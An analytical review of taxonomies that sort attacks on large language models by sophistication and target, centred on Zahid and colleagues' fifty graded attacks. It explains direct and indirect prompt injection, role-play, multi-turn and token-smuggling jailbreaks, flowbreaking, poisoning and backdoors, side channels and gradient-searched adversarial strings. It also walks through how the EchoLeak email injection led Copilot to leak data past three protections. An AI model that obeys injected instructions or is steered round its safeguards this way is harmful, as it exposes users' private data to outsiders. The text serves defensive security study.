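# Classifying attacks on large language models by sophistication and by target

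## The parts of a language model system and the ways attacks on it are sorted

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeating this prediction. Chatbots, search tools and programming assistants run on LLMs, and many organisations now connect LLMs to private documents and other software. An attack on an LLM is a deliberate attempt to make such a system misbehave, reveal information or stop working. Some attacks require only one sentence typed into a chat window, while others require a thorough knowledge of how neural networks learn or access to the data centre where the model runs.

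Researchers sort these attacks in many ways, one of which is by sophistication (the skill, inside knowledge and effort an attack requires) and by target (the model or the infrastructure that serves it). *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) presents the fullest taxonomy of this kind and grades fifty attacks as low, medium or high. Model-targeted attacks are aimed at the model's inputs, training data, parameters or outputs, while infrastructure-targeted attacks are aimed at the servers, storage, network, hardware, software or accounts used to train, store or run it.

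### One request, from the chat window to the answer

Suppose a student asks a university's course assistant when an essay is due. The question goes first to an application, a web page or phone app that the university or a supplier has built. The application then passes the question to a model that another company has probably trained and may also host. The chat field is an attack vector, meaning a route by which an attack reaches its target. Web pages, datasets and programming interfaces (APIs) are also attack vectors. Through the chat field, the student can try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse.

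The application puts a system prompt before each question the student asks. This is a block of instructions from the developer about the assistant's role and limits, and the student normally cannot read it. The model receives instructions and data as one run of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many weaknesses of LLM applications to this flaw. It likens the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old problem in which a database executes as a command something that a visitor entered as data. Prompt injection exploits the flaw in LLMs with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user.

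The assistant also needs the course handbook to answer a question about a deadline. Many applications therefore search a store of documents or the web and paste the passages they find into the model's input, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can edit one of those documents can add text to the model's input. A prompt injection that arrives in retrieved material is called indirect. The attacker does not need an account with the assistant, and the victim may be the student who asked an innocent question.

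Language model systems usually include filters. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified architecture in which guardrail systems check both the model's input and its output. Some of these filters are language models themselves. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool them too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

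The assembled text then reaches an inference server, the machine that runs the model. The server splits the text into tokens (words and pieces of words) and processes them on accelerators, which are graphics processors or similar chips. The accelerators' memory holds the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, along with working data for the conversations in progress, often those of several customers at once. An attacker can slow the server or run up the bill by sending requests that require heavy computation, or can break in through a flaw in the serving software or a stolen key. An attacker can also observe the system from outside through a side channel, where information leaks through timing, traffic size, power use or shared memory rather than the intended output. Zahid and colleagues list attacks that measure response times and others that measure the hardware's power consumption.

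Most chat services stream the answer, so the user starts reading while the model is still producing the rest. This gives an attacker two more opportunities. If a filter checks the answer only as it appears, the service may withdraw a forbidden passage after the user has already seen it. Zahid and colleagues call attacks on this behaviour flowbreaking. Someone who can observe the network may also learn something from the sizes of the encrypted pieces of the answer.

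The model's output can go beyond the student's screen. An application may insert it into a web page or run it as a command, so whoever controls the output can also control the software that uses it. An agent is a program that repeatedly lets the model choose actions and feeds the results back into its input. Vassilev and colleagues point out that hostile text encountered at any point in this loop can redirect the agent's later actions.

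### How the model came to be

Long before the student's question, someone had to collect text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need some 11 trillion tokens of training data to make the best use of its computing budget. Nobody can check that much by hand, so developers scrape it from a great many public sources. Some publishers of datasets distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the domains on the list and put new content there. Tampering with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants is poisoning. (Vassilev and colleagues use the word more widely, and also call it poisoning when an attacker alters the model's parameters directly.)

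Pre-training on this text produces a base model, which can continue any text but has not been trained to respond in a particular way. Developers then fine-tune it, usually starting with a small, carefully prepared set of example answers. Next, they collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its scores as the reward in a further round of training. The fine-tuning data, too, can come from many people the developer does not know. An attacker among them might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers planted a trigger word in the human feedback, and the word then worked as a jailbreak for any request.

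Backdoors can also come in pre-trained models, which many organisations download and adapt. In work that Vassilev and colleagues review, backdoors survived the user's own fine-tuning and even additional safety training. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, which lets a customer try to train a model to stop refusing requests.

A finished model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, also called parameters. The company may keep these files on its own servers, where a thief or an insider could copy them, or publish them for anyone to use. Anyone who has the files has white-box access and can read the parameters and compute the gradients, which show how a small change in an input or parameter would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and read answers. Some attackers have an intermediate level of access, for instance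 if they know a model's architecture but not its parameters. White-box access to an open model can also help an attacker target closed ones, since inputs worked out on the open model sometimes succeed against them too.

### The usual axes

Most published taxonomies sort attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants or what the attacker knows.

*A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 vulnerabilities into three phases of the model's life cycle: training, inference (the model answering prompts) and deployment, which here means the model's integration with interfaces, plug-ins and other software. This is useful for assigning work, because different teams, and often different companies, are responsible for each phase. The phases are not standard, though. Vassilev and colleagues use two,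 training and deployment, and count inference as part of deployment.

Wang and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal instead. An attack may breach privacy, compromise the integrity of the output, disrupt availability or enable misuse by getting the model to generate harmful or misleading content. The same technique can serve several of these goals. For example, a poisoned dataset might bias the answers or make private data easier to extract. Authors also disagree about the goal of a given attack. Wang and colleagues classify a jailbreak as misuse, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) has no misuse category and classifies it as a violation of integrity.

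Villa and colleagues also sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge of the model. They list prompt injection and jailbreaks at every level from black-box to white-box, and membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, as a black-box attack. They leave the entry blank for poisoning and backdoors. Those attacks require some knowledge of the data that developers will collect but none of the inside of the model, so a scale of knowledge about the model does not apply. Their other dimensions are the attack's entry point, phase, goal, persistence and source, none of which measures difficulty.

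NIST's taxonomy combines several ways of classifying attacks. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues start from four attacker goals (availability, integrity, privacy and misuse) and list the capability each attack requires. The attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters or a resource that the model will read, or may only be able to send queries. The taxonomy also classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by what the attacker knows. The current edition, AI 100-2 E2025, dates from March 2025. NIST replaced the file with a corrected one that April and recorded a further error in June, and its page for the report shows no successor. The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. It deliberately leaves a large group, attacks on the underlying platforms, to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so it doesn't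 cover ransomware on a model's servers, for example.

The split between model and infrastructure includes such attacks again, and it has a precedent. According to De Maio and colleagues, an earlier survey by Yao and others, covering 281 papers, separated threats inherent in AI, such as poisoning, from other threats, such as side channels and remote code execution.

None of these axes separates the attacks an ordinary student could carry out on a university's system from those that would take a specialist. Knowledge of the model comes closest, but attacks that need the same access can differ in difficulty. Zahid and colleagues describe both extracting training data and stealing a model as black-box attacks. They grade extraction low in sophistication, because they regard it as a single step of querying, and theft high, because the attacker has to design prompts, generate a dataset from the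 answers and train a copy. A grade of sophistication is supposed to capture this difference, which is useful to a defender with a limited budget. Zahid and colleagues compared their work with fourteen earlier studies and found that four had a taxonomy of attacks and none sorted attacks by complexity.

### Where the fifty attacks come from

Zahid and colleagues drew their attacks from a systematic literature review, which follows a written search protocol. They searched IEEE Xplore, SpringerLink and Scopus for work from 2020 to 2024 on large language models and security, threats, vulnerabilities or risk. The search returned 1,542 records. Removing duplicates and screening titles, keywords and abstracts left 816. They excluded another 724 after closer reading and reduced the rest to 60 in a last round. They then added ten by hand from white papers, the AI Incident Database, MITRE's ATLAS (a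 catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems) and guidance from OWASP, a foundation for software security. They excluded attacks that people carry out with the help of an LLM and studies solely about privacy.

The review protocol has some flaws. Zahid and colleagues list "attack" among their keywords but omit it from their printed search string, so they could have missed papers that used only that term. A more awkward problem is that their inclusion criteria admit preprints because, they say, most recent work appears in that form, while their exclusion criteria bar studies that are not peer-reviewed. These rules contradict each other, and in practice they seem to have followed the more lenient one. The version published in *High-Confidence Computing* in 2026 cites many preprints, and its references on flowbreaking include a *Forbes* article and two blog posts. Banning preprints would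 have excluded much of the evidence in such a young field. But Zahid and colleagues also report that they assessed the quality of the selected studies and did not publish the results, so readers cannot tell from the review which of the fifty entries rest on careful experiments and which on a single demonstration.

Of the fifty attacks, 39 target models and 11 target infrastructure. The model attacks fall into fourteen families and the infrastructure attacks into eight. These figures count rows in the tables by Zahid and colleagues, who note that some rows could overlap, since token manipulation could also count as a token-level jailbreak. The ratio does not measure where attackers strike, because a literature review covers what researchers have written about. De Maio and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the papers they selected, with 39 on inference, 18 on training and only 10 on deployment.

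## How the taxonomy places an attack

Zahid and colleagues classify each of the fifty attacks by target and by grade. Both decisions involve more judgement than a reader of the finished tables might expect.

### Three grades and three ratings

The preprint of August 2025 has these definitions:

- High: the attacker has to use specialised or advanced tactics, skills, methods or tools, or needs in-depth knowledge of the model or infrastructure.
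- Medium: the attacker performs several steps in sequence, without very specialised techniques or tools.
- Low: the attacker needs only a single step (one simple malicious prompt, for instance), or little expertise, or no internal knowledge of the model or infrastructure.

Each grade is based on three ratings, also from low to high, for the skills an attack requires, the knowledge of the model or infrastructure it requires, and its ease of exploitation. Confusingly, H for ease of exploitation means hard, so L in every column means the attack is easier to carry out. For example, Zahid and colleagues describe one attack as simple to exploit because the attacker presses a chatbot's stop button, and they rate its ease of exploitation L. They don't explain what separates a low rating from a medium one in any column.

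Direct injection, the simplest case, adds commands to the developer's instructions so that the model follows the new commands instead. Zahid and colleagues judge that it takes minimal technical knowledge and rate it low on all three counts.

The taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection as "indirect prompting". It rates skills and knowledge M, on the grounds that the attacker needs some understanding of how the application fetches its data and some expertise in manipulating the web page or document it fetches. It rates ease of exploitation L without giving a reason, although editing a page is easy enough once the attacker knows that the system reads it. The attack's grade is medium.

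In power analysis, the attacker measures how the hardware's power consumption varies while it runs the model, and tries to work out the data, parameters or architecture from the variations. Zahid and colleagues argue that this requires in-depth knowledge of the infrastructure and hardware, and the ability to find meaningful patterns in noisy data. They rate knowledge and ease of exploitation H but skills only M, and the attack's grade is high. The M is odd, since finding a signal in noise is surely an uncommon skill.

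The table gives the ratings for these attacks and for two more, adversarial prompt and dataset backdoor, which matter for working out the rule.

| Attack | Skills | Knowledge | Ease of exploitation (H = hard) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | L | L | L | Low |
| Indirect prompting | M | M | L | Medium |
| Power analysis | M | H | H | High |
| Adversarial prompt | M | L | L | Low |
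| Dataset backdoor | L | L | M | Medium |

### From three ratings to one grade

The definitions overlap, so they can't settle every grade on their own. An attack that takes several steps but no inside knowledge meets the definitions of both medium (several steps, nothing very specialised) and low (no internal knowledge). In a dataset backdoor, for example, the attacker puts poisoned training data into an open-source library and waits for a developer to train a model on it. Zahid and colleagues say this doesn't take comprehensive technical skills, which would make it low, but they grade it medium because it takes several steps.

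Requiring a low attack to meet all three conditions (a single step, little expertise and no inside knowledge) might remove the overlap, but it would leave a one-step attack that takes moderate skill without a grade. Such an attack would fail the test for low, lack the several steps that medium requires, and not be specialised enough for high.

The ratings should help here, but the preprint contains no rule for combining them. A reader can look for one by checking candidate rules against the fifty printed grades. Two simple candidates are taking the middle of the three ratings and taking the highest.

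| Ratings in the row | Attacks | Grade given | Middle rating matches | Highest rating matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 32 | The same as the ratings | 32 | 32 |
| Two high, one medium | 5 | High | 5 | 5 |
| Two medium, one low | 11 | Medium | 11 | 11 |
| Two low, one medium | 2 | Low for one, medium for the other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | | 49 | 49 |

Taking the middle of an attack's three ratings reproduces 49 of the 50 grades, and so does taking the highest. Averaging the ratings and rounding gives the same results as taking the middle one. The middle and highest ratings are the same for 48 of the attacks, so only adversarial prompt and dataset backdoor can be used to compare the two rules. Both have two low ratings and one medium, but Zahid and colleagues grade adversarial prompt low, which matches the middle rating, and dataset backdoor medium, which matches the highest,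 so no rule that treats the three ratings alike can produce both grades.

The highest rating is probably closer to what Zahid and colleagues meant. Their definition of high is a list of alternatives, any one of which is enough. They also explain that the number of steps raises dataset backdoor to medium despite the low skill it takes. The exception to this rule may come from an inconsistent rating. They write that adversarial prompt takes "basic prompt engineering skills" and rate its skills M, but they describe the knowledge needed for text-guided image generation in almost the same words and rate its skills L. If adversarial prompt were also rated L, the highest rating would match all fifty grades.

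Ignoring skills and taking the higher of the other two ratings reproduces all fifty grades as printed. Zahid and colleagues very probably did not use this rule, because they sometimes justify a grade by skill alone, but the match shows how little the skills column adds to the result.

The three columns are nearly identical. Of the 27 possible combinations of ratings, only 11 occur, and no attack has both an L and an H. Skill, knowledge and effort may go together in attacks on LLMs, or the raters may have formed an overall impression of each attack and then filled in the columns to match. Zahid and colleagues do not report whether anyone rated the attacks independently, so there is no way to tell.

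The rating for model theft suggests another reason for the similarity. Zahid and colleagues rate the knowledge required as high, even though model theft is a black-box attack, because the attacker needs extensive knowledge of LLMs. One would expect to find this general expertise under skills. A defender would want the knowledge column to show how much an outsider has to find out about one particular system. These ratings cannot reliably distinguish an expert who knows nothing about the target from an insider who knows little about machine learning, although the two are different threats.

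### What changed in the revised manuscript

The University of Waikato's repository holds a revised manuscript under the journal article's citation. Zahid and colleagues rewrote all three definitions around the three ratings and added references to each row of the tables. They also explained ease of exploitation as "operational steps", which makes the direction of that column easier to follow. They left the ratings and grades in the tables unchanged.

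An attack can now qualify as high sophistication in a third way, by requiring several coordinated steps or integration with external services. Medium covers attacks that require moderately specialised techniques, take two or three coordinated steps, or don't need full knowledge of the model or infrastructure. Low still covers attacks that take a single step, require little or no expertise, or need no internal knowledge.

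These definitions are more specific but still overlap. An attack that needs no inside knowledge also doesn't need full knowledge, so it fits both low and medium. The new wording also makes it harder to justify grades that Zahid and colleagues left unchanged. Indirect prompting usually depends on an outside website, API or shared document, which sounds like integration with external services and would make it high, but they still grade it medium. They also grade a multi-step jailbreak medium, although it wears down the model's filters through a series of prompts that isn't limited to two or three.

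The revised manuscript adds that the grade in mixed cases follows "the dominant criteria as evidenced in the literature". "Dominant" could mean the most demanding rating or the most common one, so the phrase doesn't settle which of the two candidate rules applies. The manuscript's example is an attack that takes a single step but requires detailed knowledge of the model. Such an attack would presumably be rated L for ease of exploitation and H for knowledge, but no attack in the tables has that combination, so there is no precedent for grading a new one.

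### The grades by target

Counting the rows in the two tables gives the following distribution, which is the same in the preprint and the revised manuscript.

| Target | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | 12 | 15 | 39 |
| Infrastructure | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Both | 13 | 15 | 22 | 50 |

Infrastructure attacks look harder than model attacks. Seven of the eleven are graded high (64 per cent), compared with 15 of the 39 model attacks (38 per cent), and only one infrastructure attack, the timing attack, is graded low. But with only eleven rows, moving one attack into or out of the high grade changes the infrastructure percentage by nine points. Some rows also cover much more than others. Zahid and colleagues distinguish four kinds of jailbreak and five kinds of prompt injection, but give ransomware and supply chain attacks one row each. They acknowledge that the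 difficulty of supply chain attacks varies with the type, but grade them all high. Dividing that row as finely as the jailbreaks might well have added some low and medium grades to the infrastructure side.

Three of the model grades are also uncertain because Zahid and colleagues give one grade in the text and a different one in the table.

| Attack | Grade in the text | Grade in the table |
|---|---|---|
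| Dataset poisoning | Medium | Low |
| Fine-tuning poisoning | High | Medium |
| Fine-tuned backdoor | Medium | High |

The table is probably right about the fine-tuned backdoor. Zahid and colleagues write that the attack takes in-depth knowledge and highly complex skills, either of which makes an attack high by their own definition. Their conclusion that it is medium looks like a mistake.

The other two are harder to resolve. In dataset poisoning, the attacker adds biased or harmful material to a dataset for a particular field, such as medicine. According to the text, the attacker has to understand how the dataset's curators work and what the data is for. That is a reasonable argument for a medium rating, but all three ratings in the table are low. For fine-tuning poisoning, the text states that the attacker needs specific knowledge of the API that customers use to fine-tune the model, to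 get past its moderation controls, but the table rates knowledge low.

All three contradictions are still in the revised manuscript. They hardly affect the totals because they largely cancel out. Using the grades in the text would give 11 low, 13 medium and 15 high on the model side. The contradictions matter much more to anyone looking up a particular attack, because three of the taxonomy's seven entries for poisoning and backdoors have two conflicting grades.

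A few other entries have a single grade that doesn't match their explanation. Zahid and colleagues grade data leakage medium but write that it takes "advanced expertise". They also explain that attackers carry it out through techniques such as membership inference and data extraction, yet they grade training data extraction low as a separate entry. They grade content manipulation, where attackers make a model produce fake or misleading material, high on every count, although they call it relatively easy once the attacker controls the model. The high grade may reflect the difficulty of gaining control, which other rows cover.

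### Attacks on the border between model and infrastructure

Zahid and colleagues start from two lists to assign targets, one for the model and one for the infrastructure. The model list includes parameters and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training), input, training and test data, and documentation. The infrastructure list includes deployments, storage, networks, servers and hardware. Neither list includes the application that connects the user to the model, or the filters that check inputs and outputs.

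Flowbreaking falls into this gap. The security company Knostic disclosed two attacks under that name in 2024. Both exploit a filter that checks the answer only as it appears. In Second Thoughts, the user reads or copies the answer before the service withdraws it. In Stop and Roll, the user stops the answer partway through, which in the affected services also stopped the filter, so the partial answer remains on the screen unchecked.

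Zahid and colleagues count both as attacks on the model. They describe flowbreaking as an attack on the model's reasoning and coherence, and write that the stop button breaks the flow of that reasoning. This doesn't match the account of the people who discovered it. Knostic describes flowbreaking as a matter of how user inputs and model outputs affect the other components of the application. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *Race Condition Attacks against LLMs*, likewise observes that the attacker exploits the code around the model and not the model itself. (A race condition is a flaw in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Here, the display of the answer can finish before the filter does.)

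The target matters in this case because it shows who can fix the problem. The operator of the service could hold back each part of the answer until the filter has checked it, or keep the filter running after the user presses stop. Neither change involves retraining the model. A university that bought its chatbot from one company and the underlying model from another would need to complain to the chatbot company.

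The medium grade is also debatable. Zahid and colleagues argue that Second Thoughts takes some skill in writing prompts and some knowledge of the model. But the programmer Simon Willison (2024) came across the same behaviour by accident when he asked Claude 2 to tidy up a podcast transcript. The system deleted the nearly finished result because the hosts had started talking about bomb threats. Willison says he has saved withdrawn text by quickly copying and pasting it. Capturing the answer is therefore trivial, and any difficulty must lie in getting the model to start writing something forbidden, which is the problem that jailbreaks address.

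Input inference is also hard to classify. The attacker wants to learn something sensitive from what another person has typed, and must first obtain that text. Zahid and colleagues suggest reading data as it crosses a network, exploiting a compromised API, using a backdoor, or combining these methods. They rate the attack as highly sophisticated because of the skill this takes, and they classify it as an attack on the model, along with membership inference. But the difficult part, as they describe it, happens largely on the network and in the software that carries the user's words, so the attack can succeed even when the model works as intended.

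The taxonomy places similar attacks under infrastructure. Server-side request forgery normally means tricking a server into sending requests for the attacker, but the taxonomy's entry describes someone who monitors encrypted traffic and reconstructs the model's answers from the lengths of the tokens. This entry is graded high. The entry for timing attacks is graded low and cites work on stealing users' input by measuring response times. Eavesdropping on someone else's conversation could therefore appear in three places in the taxonomy, under either target and with a grade of low or high.

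*A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models*, by Derner, Batistič and colleagues (2024), sorts these attacks differently, using three targets: the user, the model and third parties. Attacks on the user include intercepting traffic between a person and the model, and setting up a fraudulent service that passes the user's questions on. Input inference fits well here, since it harms the person whose words the attacker reads. The third-party category covers attacks that use a model against someone else. It would suit part of what Zahid and colleagues call content manipulation, where an attacker has a model write fake news to deceive the public. That example is a little surprising, since their review was meant to exclude attacks launched with LLMs.

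The categories of Derner and colleagues cannot replace the division between model and infrastructure, however, because they cover only what passes between users and a trained model. Derner and colleagues deliberately leave out conventional attacks on the hosting infrastructure, backdoors planted in training and direct edits to the model. Their categories help most where the taxonomy of Zahid and colleagues does not classify the victim.

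The border also affects the grades. Suppose an attacker trains a model with a backdoor and publishes it for others to download. This fits the entry for pre-trained backdoors, which Zahid and colleagues grade low. It also fits supply chain attacks, which they grade high and describe as including the upload of compromised models to public repositories. The fine-tuned backdoor is similar, since the attacker uploads a model with a backdoor and waits for a developer to download and adapt it. They grade it medium in the text and high in the table.

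Their reason for the low grade is weak. They assume that the attacker is an untrustworthy supplier with complete control over the training data and process, and conclude that such a supplier needs neither internal knowledge nor particular expertise. But control of the training process is a form of access, and the supplier still has to know how to train a model that is good enough to attract users and also contains a working backdoor. The high grade for supply chain attacks is better supported, since some of them do require breaking into other people's systems, but publishing one's own model doesn't.

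*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and instead divides attacks into four classes. Prompt-based attacks use malicious instructions. Token-based attacks alter the characters, words or encoding of a prompt. Gradient-based attacks use access to the model's parameters to compute an effective input. Infrastructure attacks insert material into the structures that support the model, extract material from them or modify them.

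That last class is much wider than Zahid and colleagues' infrastructure class. It includes poisoning and backdoors, because training data supports the model, as well as data and model extraction. It also includes indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the text in a knowledge base or another connected source. Zahid and colleagues assign all of these attacks to the model. The two classifications differ partly because Purpura and colleagues consider where the attacker inserts or removes something, while Zahid and colleagues mostly consider what behaves wrongly as a result.

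The wider class also has problems. Purpura and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under both infrastructure and prompt-based attacks. They also count data extraction as an infrastructure attack, although an outsider can recover training data by asking the model questions, without access to its servers or files.

Moving the line between the two targets would leave infrastructure attacks looking harder on average, but by a much smaller margin. If the seven entries for poisoning and backdoors, the three for extraction and the one for indirect prompting moved to infrastructure with their grades unchanged, infrastructure would have 22 attacks (5 low, 6 medium and 11 high) and the model would keep 28 (8 low, 9 medium and 11 high). The share of infrastructure attacks graded high would fall from 64 to 50 per cent, and the share graded low would rise from 9 to 23 per cent, while the model's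 shares would barely change.

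## Attacks through the model's input

An attacker who can only supply input can still attack a model, because any text or image that reaches the model can affect its answer. Zahid and colleagues list fifty attacks, of which twenty-one work mainly through the input. They grade seven of these low, six medium and eight high. The twenty-one attacks range from a typed command to a string of tokens that only a computer search could find.

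### Low: plain commands and disguised words

Because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text, developers train it to give the system prompt priority over what the user types. The model learns this priority from examples, so direct injection works when an attacker uses wording that those examples don't cover. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* that some of the first defences were short lines in the prompt that switched a function off, but attackers soon learned to add a line that switched it on again.

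Newer defences of this kind are more elaborate. Spotlighting marks off the untrusted material, for instance with special delimiters, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, so that the model processes the request last. Both still rely on the model not to follow instructions in the untrusted material, since no other software enforces the separation.

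Developers have made direct injection harder. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against injections typed into the chat but higher rates against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Obfuscation and token smuggling exploit the gap between what a filter detects and what the model can understand. In obfuscation, the attacker swaps words for similar ones, adds special characters or rearranges a sentence. In token smuggling, the attacker splits or encodes a banned word. A filter that searches for the word misses it, while the model can often work out the meaning because its training text included misspellings, many languages and common encodings. Many filters are also much worse at interpreting text than the models they protect. Several of the detectors that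 Nasr and colleagues tested are fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older and far smaller language model.

A person and the model can also read the same input differently. In *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, Xu and Parhi (2025) describe how an attacker can replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, so that a human reviewer sees the usual word but the model receives different tokens. Their example comes from work on backdoors, where the unusual tokens serve as a trigger.

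If the gap explains these attacks, a filter that can use the model's own understanding of the text should do better than one that examines only the text. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of jailbreak methods and defences, partly tests this by measuring what share of an attack's successes each defence removed on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Against CipherChat, which writes the request in a cipher, a separate text classifier called LlamaGuard removed 90 per cent of the successes on Mistral but only 22 per cent on Llama. Hidden State Guard, which examines the model's internal representation of the prompt, removed all of them on both models.

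Hidden State Guard did not have that advantage against MultiJail, which exploits weaknesses in how models handle different languages. It removed 20 per cent of the successful attacks on Mistral and 49 per cent on Llama, and LlamaGuard did better on both. Access to the model's internal state helps only if the model represents the disguised request as harmful.

### Medium: role-play and long conversations

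Role-play jailbreaks keep the request in readable text but place it in a different setting. The best-known type, "Do Anything Now", tells the model to play a character without restrictions. Others present the request as fiction, a hypothetical case or a step in a legitimate task. Zahid and colleagues rate these attacks as medium in sophistication because they require inventive writing and some sense of how the model responds to a role, but no technical background.

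Developers train a model to follow instructions and stay in a role, but also to refuse certain requests, and these attacks use the first kind of training to get around the second. The model learns to refuse from a limited set of examples, so a harmful request in an unfamiliar setting may look more like the requests it was trained to answer than the ones it was trained to refuse. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about ReNeLLM and PAP, two methods that did well in their tests. They say both methods get the model to do an apparently innocent task, such as writing code, and the model produces the harmful content as part of that task.

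A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the request over a conversation. It might start with a general question about history or chemistry and ask for a little more detail each time, so that no single message looks alarming. Xu and colleagues suggest that this works because safety training data consists mostly of short, single-turn exchanges, which are unlike a long dialogue. Their defence tests fit this explanation. Hidden State Guard cut the success rate of most attacks by at least 95 per cent, but it cut that of ActorBreaker, a multi-turn method, by only 32 per cent on Mistral and 46 per cent on Llama. OpenAI has since claimed that GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions.

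### Medium: instructions in someone else's document

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found an indirect prompt injection, which they called EchoLeak, that needed only one email. It could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions about an organisation's emails and files, send private data to an outsider.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the steps of an attack on Copilot. The attacker, who has no access to Copilot, sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant, phrased like an ordinary business request. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, it retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot follows the email's instructions and puts confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then requests that address automatically, as if to load a picture, which sends the details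 to the attacker.

The attack had to get past three protections. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email because of its innocent wording. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in a less common format. The software would load pictures only from approved sites, but one of the approved Microsoft services could fetch an outside address on the attacker's behalf. Only the first failure involved interpreting language. The other two were ordinary weaknesses in web software that Microsoft could correct without retraining a model.

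Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, but the only known thefts were the researchers' demonstrations. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a precedent in the same product, an injection from February 2024 that collected data from a Copilot user's inbox and hid it in a link, which the victim then had to click. EchoLeak required no click, although the victim still had to ask Copilot something.

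*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. It also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a user's Gmail. The request carrying the stolen data left from the service's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have seen it.

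EchoLeak fits the taxonomy's medium-grade entry for indirect prompting. Hiding one sentence on a web page falls under the same entry, though it takes far less work than finding and combining three flaws in a commercial product, as EchoLeak required.

### How often indirect injection now succeeds

The success rate of indirect injection depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and the figure rose to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 per cent.

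The number of attempts matters because an attacker can usually try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success with *p* = 0.178 and *k* = 200 would be practically 100 per cent. The reported figure is 78.6 per cent, which suggests that attempts are not independent and that the average rate hides a difference between tasks on which almost every attempt fails and tasks on which one soon succeeds.

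Later models do much better. The security company Gray Swan tests models with indirect injections, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's account of the results. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases, compared with 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The figure was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2 per cent.

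Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The model alone probably does not explain results like this. VentureBeat reports that in browser tests of Opus 4.8, 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. A customer who connects the same model to different software may not get the same protection.

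These figures also come from a developer reporting on its own products, but outside testing exists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring public competition that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute and several large developers, in which people search for injections that cause irreversible harm. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) presents a benchmark from such a competition, with 2,679 attacks covering 41 harmful behaviours. All the attacks had already worked against at least one model, which makes the test demanding, but a fixed collection doesn't include the new attacks that someone would invent against the next model.

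### High: searching for the input

The attacks so far use language that a person could write. In a token-level jailbreak, the attacker instead treats the input as something to optimise. Let *q* be the forbidden request, *s* a string of tokens that the attacker is free to choose, and *y* the reply the attacker wants, made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ. A model with parameters *θ* assigns a probability to each next token, so the attacker looks for

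$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s}\;p_\theta(y\mid q,s)=\arg\max_{s}\;\prod_{i=1}^{m}p_\theta(y_i\mid q,s,y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1}).$$

The best string is the one that makes the target reply most probable. The target is often only the opening of a cooperative answer, such as "Sure", because a model that starts by agreeing tends to keep cooperating.

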